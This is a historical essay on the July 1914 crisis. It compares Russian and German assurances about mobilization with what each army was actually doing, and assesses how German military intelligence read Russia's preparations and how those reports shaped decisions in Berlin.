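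The chaos the staff had predicted did not occur. Kovalenko reports that the general mobilization kept to its timetable, and in December 1914 Lukomsky, who had drafted the 1913 regulation, was decorated for the mobilization's success. This is evidence only that starting with a partial order did little damage when the general order followed within a day, since few troops can have left by train in that time. The staff's warning would have been properly tested if Russia had held to the partial mobilization for a week and sent the Moscow and Kazan corps to the Kiev district.

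### Would a workable plan have sent a clearer message?

Even with a better railway plan, a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would have affected its ally Germany. If Russia brought thirteen corps to war strength, Austria-Hungary would have to mobilize in Galicia too, and Conrad needed to know early whether to turn his B Echelon north. Germany would then have to choose between supporting Austria-Hungary and letting it face Russia alone. Bethmann Hollweg warned on 29 July that continued Russian mobilization measures would force Germany to mobilize.

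The choice of districts also made the reassurance less convincing. German planners counted on the slow arrival of Russia's distant corps, and Moscow and Kazan were among the districts that Russia was mobilizing first. Once their men had reported, the corps could go to either front. According to Sergeev, under Schedule 19 the Fourth Army would attack Austria-Hungary in variant A but go to the German front in variant G, which was for a war in which Germany sent its main forces east. A German officer who learned that the Moscow corps were mobilizing could not tell from that alone where they would fight.

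A mobilization limited to Kiev and Odessa would have been easier to interpret, because it would have involved troops near Austria-Hungary and left most of the interior alone. But it would have put fewer men in the field and done nothing to protect the weakly held railway from Lublin through Kholm, which had worried Russian officers since 1912. Russia could therefore have made its intentions clearer only by accepting more risk.

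Even a perfectly planned partial mobilization would also have gone into effect alongside the precautions that Russia was already taking against Germany.

A workable plan for partial mobilization would have helped more in St Petersburg than in Berlin. On 30 July Sazonov could tell the Tsar that each day spent on partial mobilization left the army less able to defend itself against Germany. If the districts had been able to mobilize independently, as the staff hoped they would by the end of the year, Nicholas II could have answered that Warsaw and Vilna could still mobilize on schedule if Germany moved. He had already resisted his generals once, and with that answer he might have held out for another day or two. Germany would still have had to decide how long it could wait while thirteen corps mobilized.

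## What the Russian and German governments told each other

While the Russian army prepared, Russian ministers and generals assured the Germans that it was not mobilizing. German ministers warned Russia which steps would make Germany mobilize, but the warnings changed from day to day. Most of these exchanges appear in collections that each government published after the war began to justify itself. The German Foreign Office's *Germany's Reasons for War with Russia* (1914), usually called the German White Book, is subtitled "How Russia and her Ruler betrayed Germany's confidence". The Russian government published its own telegrams in *The Russian Orange Book* (1914). Both governments chose what to print, so the most useful documents are those that embarrass the government that published them.

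### Buchanan's warning to Sazonov

On 25 July Sazonov met the British and French ambassadors and was more open with them than Russian officials would be with the Germans. Young writes in *Ambassador George Buchanan and the July Crisis* that Sazonov told them Russia had drafted a mobilization order and would publish it only if necessary, but that "preliminary preparations for mobilization" would begin at once. These preparations were the Period Preparatory to War, which came into force a few hours later.

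Sir George Buchanan, the British ambassador, asked Sazonov not to mobilize before Grey had a chance to work for peace. He warned that if Russia mobilized, Germany would not give it time to finish and would probably declare war at once. Sazonov replied that Germany was counting on British neutrality, and that there would be no war if Britain stood firmly with France and Russia. The next day Buchanan urged him to put off mobilization as long as possible and, if it did begin, to keep the troops on Russia's side of the border.

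Buchanan's prediction came true within a week. Karl Helfferich, a German banker who later served in the wartime government, cites it in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents* as proof that Russia knew a general mobilization would bring war with Germany, but he was arguing his country's case. Young is more lenient, suggesting that even on 29 July Sazonov may not have grasped that mobilization would probably mean war. That is hard to believe of a general mobilization, because Buchanan had told him so plainly. Sazonov had better grounds for optimism about a partial one, because Buchanan had not distinguished between the two, and about two days later Jagow did so in a way that suited Russia.

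Buchanan's government also weakened his warning. On 25 July Grey told the Russian ambassador in London that he had spoken to the Germans on the assumption that Russia would mobilize. He also advised that Austria-Hungary and Russia, if they mobilized, should not send troops across their borders. The Italian historian Luigi Albertini, whom Young quotes, called this "a most dangerous thing to say". Grey's words allowed Sazonov to think that Britain objected to a Russian invasion but not to Russian mobilization.

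### What Russia told Germany

At Sazonov's request, Sukhomlinov met the German military attaché, Bernhard von Eggeling, on 26 July and explained the situation on his word of honour. The German Foreign Office dates the meeting to 27 July, the date of the telegram reporting it. When Eggeling asked what a mobilization against Austria-Hungary would be for, Sukhomlinov shrugged and referred him to the diplomats. At 3 p.m. on 29 July, Yanushkevich repeated the assurance on his word of honour. That day Sazonov also gave Pourtalès an assurance, and Russia's embassy in Berlin announced the partial mobilization. The table compares the main statements with what Russia was doing.

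| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhomlinov, 26 July: Russia has not ordered mobilization. | True | The first mobilization order went out three days later. |
| Sukhomlinov: Russia is making only general preparations. | Incomplete | The Period Preparatory to War had begun that day throughout European Russia, including the districts facing Germany. |
| Sukhomlinov: the army has called up no reservists and taken no horses. | Incomplete, possibly false | There was no general call-up. But some reservists were reporting for exercises that month, and German officials later concluded that the army had been requisitioning horses since 26 July. |
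| Sukhomlinov: if Austria-Hungary crosses the Serbian frontier, Russia will mobilize Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan. | Incomplete | He named the right districts, but Russia mobilized them before Austria-Hungary invaded. |
| Sukhomlinov: Russia will under no circumstances mobilize Warsaw, Vilna or St Petersburg. | False | Yanushkevich sent a warning of general mobilization two days later, and Russia ordered it on 30 July. |
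| Yanushkevich, 29 July: Russia has not called up a single man or horse anywhere. | False, if Russian prisoners remembered correctly | The prisoners described reservists joining several regiments before that date. |
| Yanushkevich: the Tsar wants no mobilization on the fronts facing Germany. | Misleading | The Tsar had signed an order for general mobilization. |
| Sazonov, 29 July: Russia is taking no steps against Germany. | False | Russia was preparing the Vilna district, which faced only Germany, and had moved cavalry up to the East Prussian border. |
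| Official notice, 29 July: Russia is mobilizing four districts against Austria-Hungary. | Incomplete | Russia was also preparing against Germany, and had not yet sent the order. |

Sukhomlinov was right to deny that Russia had ordered mobilization, but Eggeling had already concluded that it had. In a message of 26 July he told the German General Staff that Russia had certainly ordered Kiev and Odessa to mobilize. He thought this doubtful for Warsaw and Moscow and improbable elsewhere. He was mistaken, but the early measures of the Period Preparatory to War looked much like the beginning of a mobilization. Sukhomlinov could have explained them by mentioning the 1913 regulation, but he did not do so in the conversation that Eggeling reported.

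By 29 July Eggeling had many reports of reservists joining the army, including in Warsaw and Vilna. He told Yanushkevich that the assurance "placed me before a riddle". Yanushkevich replied that the reports were wrong, though there might have been a false alarm here and there. Eggeling telegraphed Berlin that he considered the conversation an attempt to mislead him about the extent of the measures.

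Eggeling probably exaggerated the call-up, since German officers still had not found a general call-up the following evening. But he was right that Yanushkevich was hiding something, because the staff had held the signed order for general mobilization since that morning. Yanushkevich had limited his promise to the situation at 3 p.m. and refused to guarantee the future. Even his remark about the Tsar may have been true in a narrow sense, because Nicholas II did not want to mobilize against Germany and cancelled the order that evening. But Eggeling could not have guessed from the remark that the Tsar had already signed.

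Sazonov's assurance to Pourtalès is harder to defend. Trachtenberg calls it "certainly untrue" in the forum that Jervis and colleagues published. Sazonov may have meant that Russia had no hostile intentions towards Germany. Similarly, the Russian chargé d'affaires in Berlin told Jagow the same day that whatever Russia had done was "in no wise directed against Germany". But the Germans wanted to know what the army was doing, and Sazonov knew it was preparing to mobilize, since he had told Buchanan so four days earlier.

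Sazonov's political assurances were vague rather than false. On 27 July he told Pourtalès that the powers should build "a golden bridge" for Austria-Hungary, and that there must be a way to teach Serbia a deserved lesson while sparing its sovereign rights. At about the same time he telegraphed Paris that Russia would reject any pressure for moderation. Trachtenberg suspects that Sazonov may have softened his language to gain time for the army. The telegram doesn't prove this, because a government can want a settlement and still refuse to let its ally push it into one. But Sazonov did not say what lesson Serbia might receive, so Pourtalès had little to pass on to Vienna.

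Partial mobilization was the one measure that Russia announced openly. In its notice, Russia explained that it was responding to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war and to mobilization measures covering most of the Austro-Hungarian army. Helfferich objects that Austria-Hungary had mobilized only eight corps, while Russia was mobilizing thirteen. Eight corps were only half the army. The Russians may have believed what they wrote, since their General Staff had counted thirteen Austro-Hungarian corps and their ambassador in Vienna had wrongly telegraphed on 28 July that Austria-Hungary had signed an order for general mobilization. But on the day of the notice Sazonov complained to Pourtalès of only eight corps, so Germany received two Russian versions of the threat that was supposed to justify the measure.

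The notice was also out of step with events in St Petersburg, and became accurate only when the Tsar changed his mind that evening.

### What Germany told Russia

According to the German White Book, Berlin instructed Pourtalès on 26 July to warn Russia that its "preparatory military measures" would force Germany to mobilize, that mobilization meant war, and that the war would be against France as well as Russia. But the telegram to Pourtalès printed among the documents for that date is much milder, expressing only the hope that Russia would do nothing to threaten the peace of Europe seriously. Bethmann Hollweg may have sent two telegrams that day, and Trachtenberg treats the severe warning as genuine. Helfferich relies on it for his claim that Russia had heard in good time that mobilization meant war. The German Foreign Office weakened his case by leaving the severe warning out of the documents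 and printing the milder telegram.

Even the severe version was a poor guide to what Germany would do. Russia was already taking preparatory measures when Bethmann Hollweg sent it, and continued them for days without Germany mobilizing. Sazonov could reasonably have concluded that Germany would tolerate more than it said it would. Bethmann Hollweg was more precise in a telegram to London the same day, writing that he expected Russia to call up several classes of reservists at any moment, that this would amount to mobilization, and that Germany would then have to respond.

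About a day later Jagow, the German foreign secretary, indicated that Germany would not mobilize if Russia mobilized only against Austria-Hungary. On 29 July the British cabinet still understood this to be Germany's position. Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, wrote in his journal that Germany would not mobilize unless Russia did so "on her Western frontier", by which he presumably meant the frontier with Germany. Jagow's assurance contradicted the severe warning of 26 July. It also contradicted what Eggeling, the German military attaché, had told Sukhomlinov, that Germany would find even a mobilization against Austria-Hungary "very menacing".

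German diplomats continued to sound fairly calm for most of 29 July. According to the Russian chargé's report, Jagow said a mobilization on the Austrian frontier would make it harder for Austria-Hungary to reach an understanding with Russia, but he did not threaten a German response. When Sazonov told Pourtalès that the partial mobilization was about to begin, Pourtalès called it "a grave mistake", according to Mental Floss' popular account *The Opening Shots of The Great War*.

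Between 6 and 7 p.m. Pourtalès returned with a message from Bethmann Hollweg that Germany would be forced to mobilize if Russia continued its military measures. As Sazonov understood it, the warning covered all of Russia's preparations, including the partial mobilization that Jagow had seemed to accept. He telegraphed Paris that Germany had decided to mobilize if Russia did not stop its preparations. Russia could not comply, he wrote, so it had to speed up its preparations and assume that war was "probably inevitable".

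Sazonov's conclusion was reasonable if the warning meant what he thought. If Germany would mobilize even against a partial mobilization, Russia would face war with both Germany and Austria-Hungary without having prepared properly for either. But Sazonov had treated a conditional warning as a settled decision, and his telegram wrongly claimed that Russia had started its preparations in response to Austria-Hungary's mobilization. Russia had decided on the Period Preparatory to War on 25 July. In the telegrams that the Russian government published, the first report of Austria-Hungary's mobilization came from the acting Russian consul in Prague and is dated 26 July.

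Defenders of Germany replied that the message only repeated earlier warnings, and that Sazonov called it a threat to justify a mobilization Russia had already decided on. The order of events partly supports them, because the Tsar had signed the general order before Pourtalès arrived. The warning also did not stop the Tsar from choosing partial mobilization later that evening. It probably mattered more the next day, when Sazonov had to persuade him to return to general mobilization, because Russia could no longer expect Germany to tolerate a partial one.

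Pourtalès took a softer line on 30 July. He asked whether an Austro-Hungarian promise to respect Serbia's integrity would satisfy Russia and, if not, on what conditions Russia would suspend its preparations. Sazonov dictated a reply that Russia would stop if Austria-Hungary recognized that the dispute had become a European question and dropped the demands that violated Serbia's sovereign rights. This offered Germany a way to halt the preparations, but only by changing Austria-Hungary's policy. The reply did not specify whether Russia would cancel the partial mobilization, end the Period Preparatory to War, or only refrain from further measures.

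### Did either side state a threshold?

Russia came closer than Germany to specifying what would make it mobilize. Sukhomlinov told Eggeling that Russia would mobilize the four districts if Austria-Hungary crossed the Serbian frontier. Russia gave Austria-Hungary the same warning on 27 July, and Sazonov repeated it to Buchanan the next day. But Russia mobilized after Austria-Hungary declared war and bombarded Belgrade. Austro-Hungarian troops did not invade until August, so a German who took the warning literally would have expected more time.

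Before 31 July, Germany did not give Russia a single threshold for unacceptable military measures. Its officials objected variously to preparatory measures, a call-up of reservists, a mobilization facing Germany, and any further Russian measures. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop all military measures against both Germany and Austria-Hungary within twelve hours. This demand was clear, but Russia had already ordered general mobilization and would have had to reverse it. Goschen asked why Germany had made the demand harder to accept by including measures against Austria-Hungary. The reply, printed in *A Popular History of The Great War*, was that otherwise Russia could claim that its whole mobilization was directed only against Austria-Hungary. Four days earlier, Jagow had offered to distinguish between mobilization against Austria-Hungary and mobilization against Germany, but Germany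 gave up that distinction because it did not trust Russia to observe it. Yet Jagow soon relied on it again, saying that all would have been well if Russia had not mobilized against Germany, according to a report from Goschen dated 2 August and printed in the same book.

To make its position clear, Germany would have had to say by 27 July whether it would mobilize if Russia mobilized the four southern districts, and which measures in Warsaw and Vilna it would not accept. The foreign ministry, the chancellor and the General Staff would have had to give the same answer. Germany would also have had to explain why its own mobilization meant war, which Bethmann Hollweg could not fully do because he did not know about the plan for an immediate attack on Liège. In its demand of 31 July, Germany threatened mobilization rather than war, and the next day the Tsar was still asking the Kaiser to guarantee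 that German mobilization did not mean war.

Russia would have had to disclose the Period Preparatory to War and its limits. Germany had shown that such a disclosure could be simple. On 29 July Bethmann Hollweg told his ambassador in Paris to warn France that Germany might declare a state of imminent danger of war, and added that this did not mean mobilization or a call for the reserves. Russia could have said much the same about the Period, but it would also have had to mention the clause that allowed it to call up reservists for training near the frontier, which would have made the explanation less reassuring.

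Both governments had some reason to stay vague. If Germany named a precise limit, Russia could safely do everything short of it. Jagow's assurance had something of this effect by encouraging Sazonov to think that Russia could mobilize thirteen corps without a German response. By describing its preparations, Russia would reveal their extent to the German General Staff and might provoke the response it was trying to avoid.

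The Germans would also have needed a way to check a clear statement. Trachtenberg notes that on 30 July the French urged Russia to continue its preparations while claiming to slow them for the sake of peace. If the Germans had suspected such advice, they would have had good reason to distrust even an honest Russian promise. Yanushkevich had offered to put his assurance in writing, but the attaché, Eggeling, doubted that it was true, which a written copy could not settle. He would have learned more if the Russians had let him visit the garrisons in Warsaw and Vilna to see whether reservists were arriving.

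## What German intelligence saw

Eggeling could not inspect the Russian garrisons, so the General Staff in Berlin had to work out what was happening inside them from spies, travellers, consuls and its own soldiers on the frontier. Ulrich Trumpener reconstructed this effort in *War Premeditated?* (1976), mainly from an unpublished history of German army intelligence by Friedrich Gempp, who was the intelligence officer at Königsberg, in East Prussia, in July 1914. Gempp became deputy chief of army intelligence during the war and ran its successor, the Abwehr, until 1927.

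Gempp never finished his history, and the Allies found a rough typescript among captured German military papers. Some intelligence offices had destroyed their records in 1918 and 1919, so he filled the gaps with colleagues' recollections and private papers. Trumpener checked his account against documents that survived elsewhere and found it generally very reliable. Gempp had an interest in making his own service look competent, but unlike the General Staff in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* (1919), he was not arguing in public about who started the war. More recent work has added little about the days before the war. Lemke (2026), reviewing Markus Pöhlmann's comparative history of German, French and British military intelligence, finds its treatment of the eve of the war superficial. He agrees with Pöhlmann that the size of the war-guilt debate is partly to blame.

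### How the service worked

Section IIIb of the General Staff, which Major Walter Nicolai had headed since April 1913, gathered intelligence for the army. According to 1914-1918-online, it had one desk for Russia and another for France, and neglected the British Empire. The navy ran its own spies in Britain. Nicolai's Russia specialist before the war was Gunther Frantz, who later wrote that Russia was to blame for the war. Gérald Arboit, who reviewed Pöhlmann's book, describes German military intelligence as closely tied to the General Staff's strategy, which in the east depended on how soon Russia would be ready.

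Much of the detail came from intelligence officers whom the General Staff posted to army corps headquarters in the frontier districts. A Russian officer with a copy of the published army list could identify them, because it placed them right after the regular staff officers, nearly always with a note that they were on assignment to the General Staff. Because southern Alsace belonged to the Karlsruhe corps district, the officer at Karlsruhe had to watch the French fortress area of Belfort, although his colleague in Strasbourg was much closer.

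Section IIIb had resident agents inside Russia, including one in Ukraine. In a crisis it also sent in "tension travellers" to observe the army and report back. It had tried this once before, in March 1914, when German and Russian newspapers were attacking each other's countries. One of the July travellers, Stratton, was an executive of the London company Pyrene. He did not return until September, after the war had begun. He later went back to Russia for Germany but would not work against Britain. Another traveller, Henoumont, was more useful and made two round trips to Warsaw before the end of July.

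Nicolai sent a circular about the crisis to his frontier officers on 25 July, two days after the ultimatum to Serbia. His letters to Karlsruhe are numbered 4323 on that day and 5768 on 28 July. If both numbers come from one register, his section handled more than 1,400 items in three days. The late start fits poorly with the suggestion of the East German historian Fritz Klein and his co-authors that Berlin began concrete preparations for war right after 6 July, but it does not rule it out. A staff that expected war might have held its travellers back to avoid alarming Russia.

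### The assessment board

Nicolai's section collected reports but did not have the final word on what they meant. On 26 July the General Staff set up a board to interpret them, made up of its 10th Department and one officer each from the 1st, 2nd and 3rd Departments and Section IIIb. The board issued its first report, headed "strictly secret", the next day. 1914-1918-online's *Abteilung III b* credits the section with building a modern system that combined all kinds of sources "from scratch" during the war, so the officers who had to judge the Russian measures in July 1914 were improvising.

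The board wrote four daily reports, from 27 to 30 July, each covering the news received up to about 4 p.m. Colonel von Griesheim signed the last three. Only the report of 29 July became public soon after the war. Trumpener found the others in the files of the Württemberg war minister in Stuttgart.

The General Staff's 1919 pamphlet has the fullest list of individual reports, giving those that arrived by 10 p.m. each day. The editors claimed to have included only news that came from a reliable source or from several places in agreement. After each list they set out the conclusions that "could be drawn" at the time. This ambiguous wording allowed them to give the conclusions they would have liked the staff to draw. On 27 July these differed from the conclusions the staff actually drew.

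### 26 and 27 July: the mobilization that had not happened

The best report of 26 July was that all troops in European Russia had orders to return at once from their summer camps to their garrisons, which was correct. Other news was harder to interpret. The 1st Guard Cavalry Division had returned to St Petersburg the day before, but to put down unrest among workers. Officer cadets in the capital had received their commissions three weeks early, and the government had banned the publication of certain military news for a year. The frontier guards were doing nothing unusual. The 1919 editors reasoned that Russia had probably not ordered mobilization, since the frontier posts would have reported it directly.

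Berlin received contradictory reports about whether Russia had ordered mobilization. A businessman back from Russia thought mobilization was under way, though slowly. Sazonov guaranteed Pourtalès that no order had gone out, but admitted to "certain military preparations" so that Russia would not be taken by surprise. In one message, Eggeling passed on rumours, which he called unconfirmed, that Russia had ordered the Warsaw, Moscow, Kiev and Odessa districts to mobilize. In another message of the same date, he was certain about Kiev and Odessa.

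Alexander Izvolsky, the Russian ambassador to France, seemed to confirm Eggeling's report. He told a Russian gendarmerie officer at the frontier station of Wirballen that Kiev and Odessa had received the mobilization order on the evening of 25 July, and his remark somehow reached Berlin the next day. The French military attaché in St Petersburg sent Paris the same news, so Trumpener thinks Eggeling can hardly be blamed. All three men were wrong. Russia's ministers had approved a partial mobilization in principle on 25 July, and a garbled account of that decision may have been going round St Petersburg. If so, the agreement between these well-placed witnesses was weak evidence, because they had all heard the same story.

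The board accepted Eggeling's message. In its report of 27 July it assumed that Russia had already ordered mobilization in Kiev and Odessa, which Russia did not do until more than two days later. The 1919 editors printed the message among that day's news but left the mistake out of their conclusions, which deal only with the frontier and with precautionary measures. In their entry for 28 July, however, they wrote that it had become "doubtful again" whether Russia had ordered mobilization, so the staff must have thought the matter more or less settled before then.

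The premature withdrawal of Russian frontier guards at three places caused a false alarm on 27 July. The guards came under the finance ministry in peacetime, but they were well trained and would fight alongside the army in war. German intelligence knew from many earlier reports that their withdrawal should mean mobilization, but the editors treated the news cautiously because it came from so few places.

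German intelligence was surer about the cover troops. Three separate reports described three trains arriving at Wirballen at 3 a.m. with 300 men of the 109th Infantry Regiment and a battery of guns. A lesser sign of military preparation was a telegram recalling a Russian General Staff colonel from Kösen, in Germany, to Warsaw. But the German consul in Kiev reported that artillery had left the city heading east, away from Austria-Hungary.

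### 28 and 29 July

The reports multiplied on 28 July. Frontier guards were withdrawing at five more places, and demolition parties had arrived at Kalisz and Wirballen. The army had sealed off the fortress of Ossowiec and laid mines off Dünamünde, near Riga. Infantry were guarding railways near Warsaw and Kovno, and the state bank was moving its gold out of Warsaw. The editors counted only the railway guards and the mines as certain.

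There were also four reports of reservists joining their units, and many more that mobilization was in progress, mostly in Odessa, Kiev and Warsaw. Eggeling disagreed. He had changed his mind after the Russian minister Sukhomlinov gave him his word of honour, and now thought that Russia had not ordered mobilization but had taken very extensive preparatory measures. This was the most accurate judgement sent to Berlin that week, and Eggeling reached it partly because he believed Sukhomlinov, who was telling the truth on this point.

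The board's second report used the word *Grenzschutz* ("frontier protection"), which Trumpener takes to mean cover troops. The word fairly describes what Russia had put on the German frontier by then.

The most useful news of 29 July was that some of the frontier guards had returned to their posts. The editors took this as confirmation that Russia had not ordered mobilization, "at least on the German frontier". They were right, and the guards' return was better evidence than any of the direct reports about mobilization. Other news was more threatening. Russian soldiers were digging trenches and gun positions at Wirballen, according to three reports, and preparing quarters for 2,000 men at Filipowo. Forty Russian deserters crossed into Silesia at Myslowitz.

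In the south, troops from Odessa, three regiments from Kishinev and a large part of the Kiev garrison were heading for the Austrian frontier. Reuters reported that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization in the south and south-west on the evening of 28 July, about a day too early. Russia's official notice arrived on the evening of 29 July, after the board had finished that day's report. That report, the only one historians could read soon after the war, therefore describes the situation just before the partial mobilization.

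### 30 July

Section IIIb heard from two of its own people during the night and the next morning. Henoumont, just back from his second trip to Warsaw, telegraphed that he had seen many troop trains heading from Kiev towards the Austrian border. The agent in the Ukraine cabled that the 9th Infantry Division had left Poltava for Kiev. The 1919 pamphlet includes the same news about the 9th Division without naming a source, so Gempp and the General Staff support each other on the division's move.

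News about Russian cavalry worried the General Staff most. Advance units of two cavalry divisions were close to the East Prussian border, and three more divisions seemed to be assembling further south. Russia kept its cavalry almost at war strength in peacetime. The staff believed the twelve divisions stationed along the western frontier could assemble within hours and ride into Germany or Austria-Hungary.

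Some of that day's reports must have been baffling. The authorities in Kalisz had issued a mobilization order at midnight and then withdrawn it. In Warsaw people expected the order at noon, but nothing happened. The General Staff later established from official files that the order had been posted in the districts of Łuków and Grodzisk on 29 July, and supposed that officials there had published a confidential order too soon.

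German agents were apparently seeing traces of a general mobilization that Russia had almost begun. The German General Staff did not connect these traces with Yanushkevich's warning order of 28 July or with the order that the Tsar signed and cancelled the next day. Because Berlin did not know that the Tsar had changed his mind, it could not tell reports based on these traces from other false reports.

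### Confirming the general mobilization

Russia's telegrams ordering general mobilization left St Petersburg shortly after 6 p.m. on 30 July. The effects were visible from Germany that night. From 10 p.m., Russian guardhouses were burning near Słupca, opposite the province of Posen. At 2 a.m., the Russians blew up a railway bridge at Granica. In Mława and in Herby, on the Silesian border, red placards announced the call-up.

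According to Trumpener, officers in Berlin were at first somewhat sceptical, while the three corps commanders in East and West Prussia were not surprised. After a long ride along the border, one of them, General Hermann von François, telegraphed his wife from Memel on the morning of 30 July, hinting that the "music" was about to start. He was right, but he could not have known it, because the Tsar did not agree to general mobilization until that afternoon.

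The scepticism in Berlin was reasonable. For days people had been reporting a nonexistent mobilization in the Warsaw district, and the order in Kalisz had lasted only a few hours. Even the placards in Mława reportedly applied only to the surrounding province.

By noon on 31 July the Germans had more direct evidence. A German official from Goldenau, in East Prussia, had a written Russian order setting the mobilization at nearby Rajgrod for 7 a.m. that day. Guards were leaving the entire length of the frontier, and placards had appeared in many towns. Pourtalès telegraphed that Russia had ordered the general mobilization of its army and fleet, with 31 July as the first day. Berlin had taken roughly eighteen hours to confirm the mobilization.

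By that evening every intelligence post had confirmed the call-up. The Russians had put up red notices for the mobilization, blue ones for the militia and white ones for the delivery of horses. Russia could hide much of the Period Preparatory to War because only officers and officials needed to know about it, but it could not hide a general mobilization for long, since every reservist had to hear of it.

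### What the reports got right, exaggerated and missed

The table compares the reports that reached Berlin by the evening of 30 July with what is known of the Russian measures.

| Subject | What Berlin heard | What Russia had done | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer camps | On 26 July, that all troops in European Russia were returning to garrison | Ordered exactly this | Right, and prompt |
| Railway guards, port mines, removal of gold | From 28 July, in several places | Begun all three under the Period Preparatory to War | Right |
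| Cover troops at Mława | That the 6th Hussars had arrived on 29 July | Sent them there by noon on 27 July | Right, but two days late |
| Cover troops at Kalisz | On 30 July, in three reports, that a rifle regiment had arrived | Sent at least one battalion of it | Probably exaggerated |
| Frontier guards | On 27 and 28 July, that some were withdrawing | Given no such order | Right about the guards, misleading as a sign of mobilization |
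| Reservists | From 28 July, scattered call-ups | Called up some men for exercises, but made no general call-up before 30 July | Partly right, and easy to overrate |
| Kiev and Odessa districts | On 26 and 27 July, that they were mobilizing | Ordered this around midnight on 29 July | Wrong when reported |
| Warsaw district | From 26 July, repeatedly, that it was mobilizing | Ordered this on the evening of 30 July | Wrong until then |
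| First general mobilization order | Only confusing local traces | Signed and cancelled it on 29 July | Missed |

Most of the errors overstated Russia's preparations. Berlin's informants were good at noticing trains, trenches and closed bridges, and they often reported these as a mobilization. The Warsaw reports were wrong for the longest time, but the staff had stopped taking them literally by 29 July. The mistake about Kiev and Odessa did more harm because it entered a formal assessment and stayed there for about a day.

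The reports and conclusions that the General Staff printed for these days do not mention the Period Preparatory to War by name. This is surprising, since the editors remarked that Germans had heard a good deal about such a period before the war. German troops had not yet captured the text of the 1913 regulation. An officer who had it could have compared the incoming reports with it and seen that nearly everything reported belonged to a single plan that stopped short of mobilization.

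### Preparations against Austria-Hungary or against Germany

Until 29 July neither the incoming reports nor the printed conclusions systematically distinguished measures aimed at Austria-Hungary from measures aimed at Germany. The intelligence officers were stationed on the German frontier and reported what was opposite them, down to the closing of a frontier guard hospital at Rypin. For the Austrian frontier Berlin depended on a consul, the attaché and a few agents. It therefore saw the precautions against Germany in detail and the movements in the south only in outline. This probably made Russia's preparations look more anti-German than they were, although the measures in the Vilna district could only have been aimed at Germany.

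The staff came closest to drawing a distinction on 30 July, when it knew that the Odessa, Kiev, Moscow and Kazan districts were mobilizing but had only vague reports of mobilization in the Vilna and St Petersburg districts. It thought that Warsaw would follow very soon. Frontier guards opposite Austria-Hungary were still at their posts, though they had sent their baggage away. The board's report that day listed towns where Russia had reportedly imposed martial law: Kovno, Grodno, Riga, Libau, Białystok and Vilna, all in the north-west, facing Germany and the Baltic.

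Preparations in the Warsaw military district were the hardest to interpret because it bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary. Berlin heard that two infantry regiments from in and around Warsaw had boarded trains for Sosnowiec on the night of 27 July. Sosnowiec lay where the German, Austrian and Russian frontiers met, so an observer at the station could not have known whether the regiments would face Silesia or Galicia.

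In a 1919 pamphlet, the German General Staff claimed that the distinction between partial and general mobilization had never been real. It called the partial mobilization a disguise, since the order covered two-thirds of European Russia and included the reserve divisions of the interior, which could fight on either front. The pamphlet is partly right about the reserve divisions. But by its own account, on the evening of 30 July the staff could still use reports to distinguish the four districts that Russia had openly mobilized from the three in the north and west about which it was unsure.

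## Whether the Russian measures changed German decisions

By 30 July German officers knew roughly what the Russian army was doing. That knowledge helped to cause the war only if it changed a decision in Berlin. Between 28 and 31 July the generals pressed for military measures. Bethmann Hollweg at first refused, then tried for about a day to restrain Austria-Hungary, and finally gave way to the generals. Historians disagree over how far Russia's preparations explain each of these steps.

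### The belief that Russia was bluffing

For most of July Germany followed a policy of localization, which meant encouraging Austria-Hungary to punish Serbia while persuading the other powers to stay out. The policy could succeed only if Russia backed down. In the forum that Jervis and colleagues published, Trachtenberg argues that German leaders kept to it for so long because they thought Russia was bluffing. On 18 July a Bavarian diplomat in Berlin reported that Arthur Zimmermann, the under-secretary at the foreign ministry, was counting on a Russian bluff and thought Russia liked to threaten war but was reluctant to fight for others.

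Berlin's confidence that Russia was bluffing rested partly on hope. Schuker notes that Zimmermann apparently put the chance of a general war at 90 per cent in early July. Bethmann Hollweg did not take a Russian retreat for granted either. According to Riezler's diary, he thought on 6 July that an attack on Serbia could lead to a world war, and he expected such a war to overturn everything that existed, whoever won.

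That hope made the first reports from Russia easier to discount. A bluffing government also moves troops, so civilian leaders in Berlin could hear that Russia was preparing and still expect it to give way. But Russia was trying to hide many of the preparations that Berlin learned about from 26 July. A bluffing government would have had little reason to hide them, so the secrecy was a reason to think Russia might really fight. Moltke seems to have drawn this conclusion before the civilians did.

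### Moltke's memorandum

Moltke set out his view in an appraisal for Bethmann Hollweg, available in English as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914). Trachtenberg dates the appraisal to 28 July, but the printed text is dated 29 July. Moltke probably finished it before the evening of 29 July, because he described Russia's partial mobilization as planned but not yet ordered.

Most of the memorandum is an argument about alliances. If Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would face the Russian army as well, and would have to mobilize the other half of its own army to protect itself. Moltke thought a clash with Russia would then be inevitable, and the alliance would oblige Germany to mobilize too. Russia would respond by mobilizing its remaining districts, claim that Germany was attacking it, and call on France for help. He thought the resulting war would destroy European civilization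 for decades.

In this sequence Germany mobilizes because Austria-Hungary has to, and Russia's secret head start plays no part. Moltke treated the Austro-Hungarian campaign as fixed and did not consider that Germany might avoid the sequence by asking its ally to stop, which Bethmann Hollweg tried to do soon afterwards.

Moltke raised Russia's secret measures when he wrote about how much time Germany had. He accused Russia of having "cleverly orchestrated this affair" by promising that it had not yet mobilized while preparing so thoroughly that it could advance a few days after announcing mobilization. In his last paragraph he warned that Russia and France would soon be able to mobilize faster than Germany, so Germany's position was getting worse by the day.

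Moltke was right about Austria-Hungary's eight corps, the Russian preparations and the assurances that concealed them. But he was wrong to think the Russian army could advance within days, since the Period Preparatory to War could have saved it five days at most. His conclusion depended on how much time Germany had lost, but he gave no estimate of this.

In his memorandum, Moltke asked only that Germany find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk war, although the introduction to the English text describes him as pushing for pre-emptive mobilization. Bethmann Hollweg sent his warning to St Petersburg on 29 July. In *The First World War*, Rauchensteiner calls it almost an ultimatum and places it directly after Moltke's explanation of how the alliances would work. The Russian preparations, as Moltke described them, therefore probably led to at least one German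 decision, the warning, which made Russia less willing to wait.

### Falkenhayn's request and the chancellor's refusal

On 29 July Falkenhayn asked for a declaration of the state of imminent danger of war. Bethmann Hollweg refused and agreed only to smaller precautions such as guarding the railways.

Fear of a Russian head start does not easily explain Falkenhayn's request, because he thought Germany could safely let Russia start first. He may have wanted an ordinary precaution while Russia and France were taking theirs, or he may have been readier than the chancellor to fight. In either case, he did not share Moltke's belief that every day counted.

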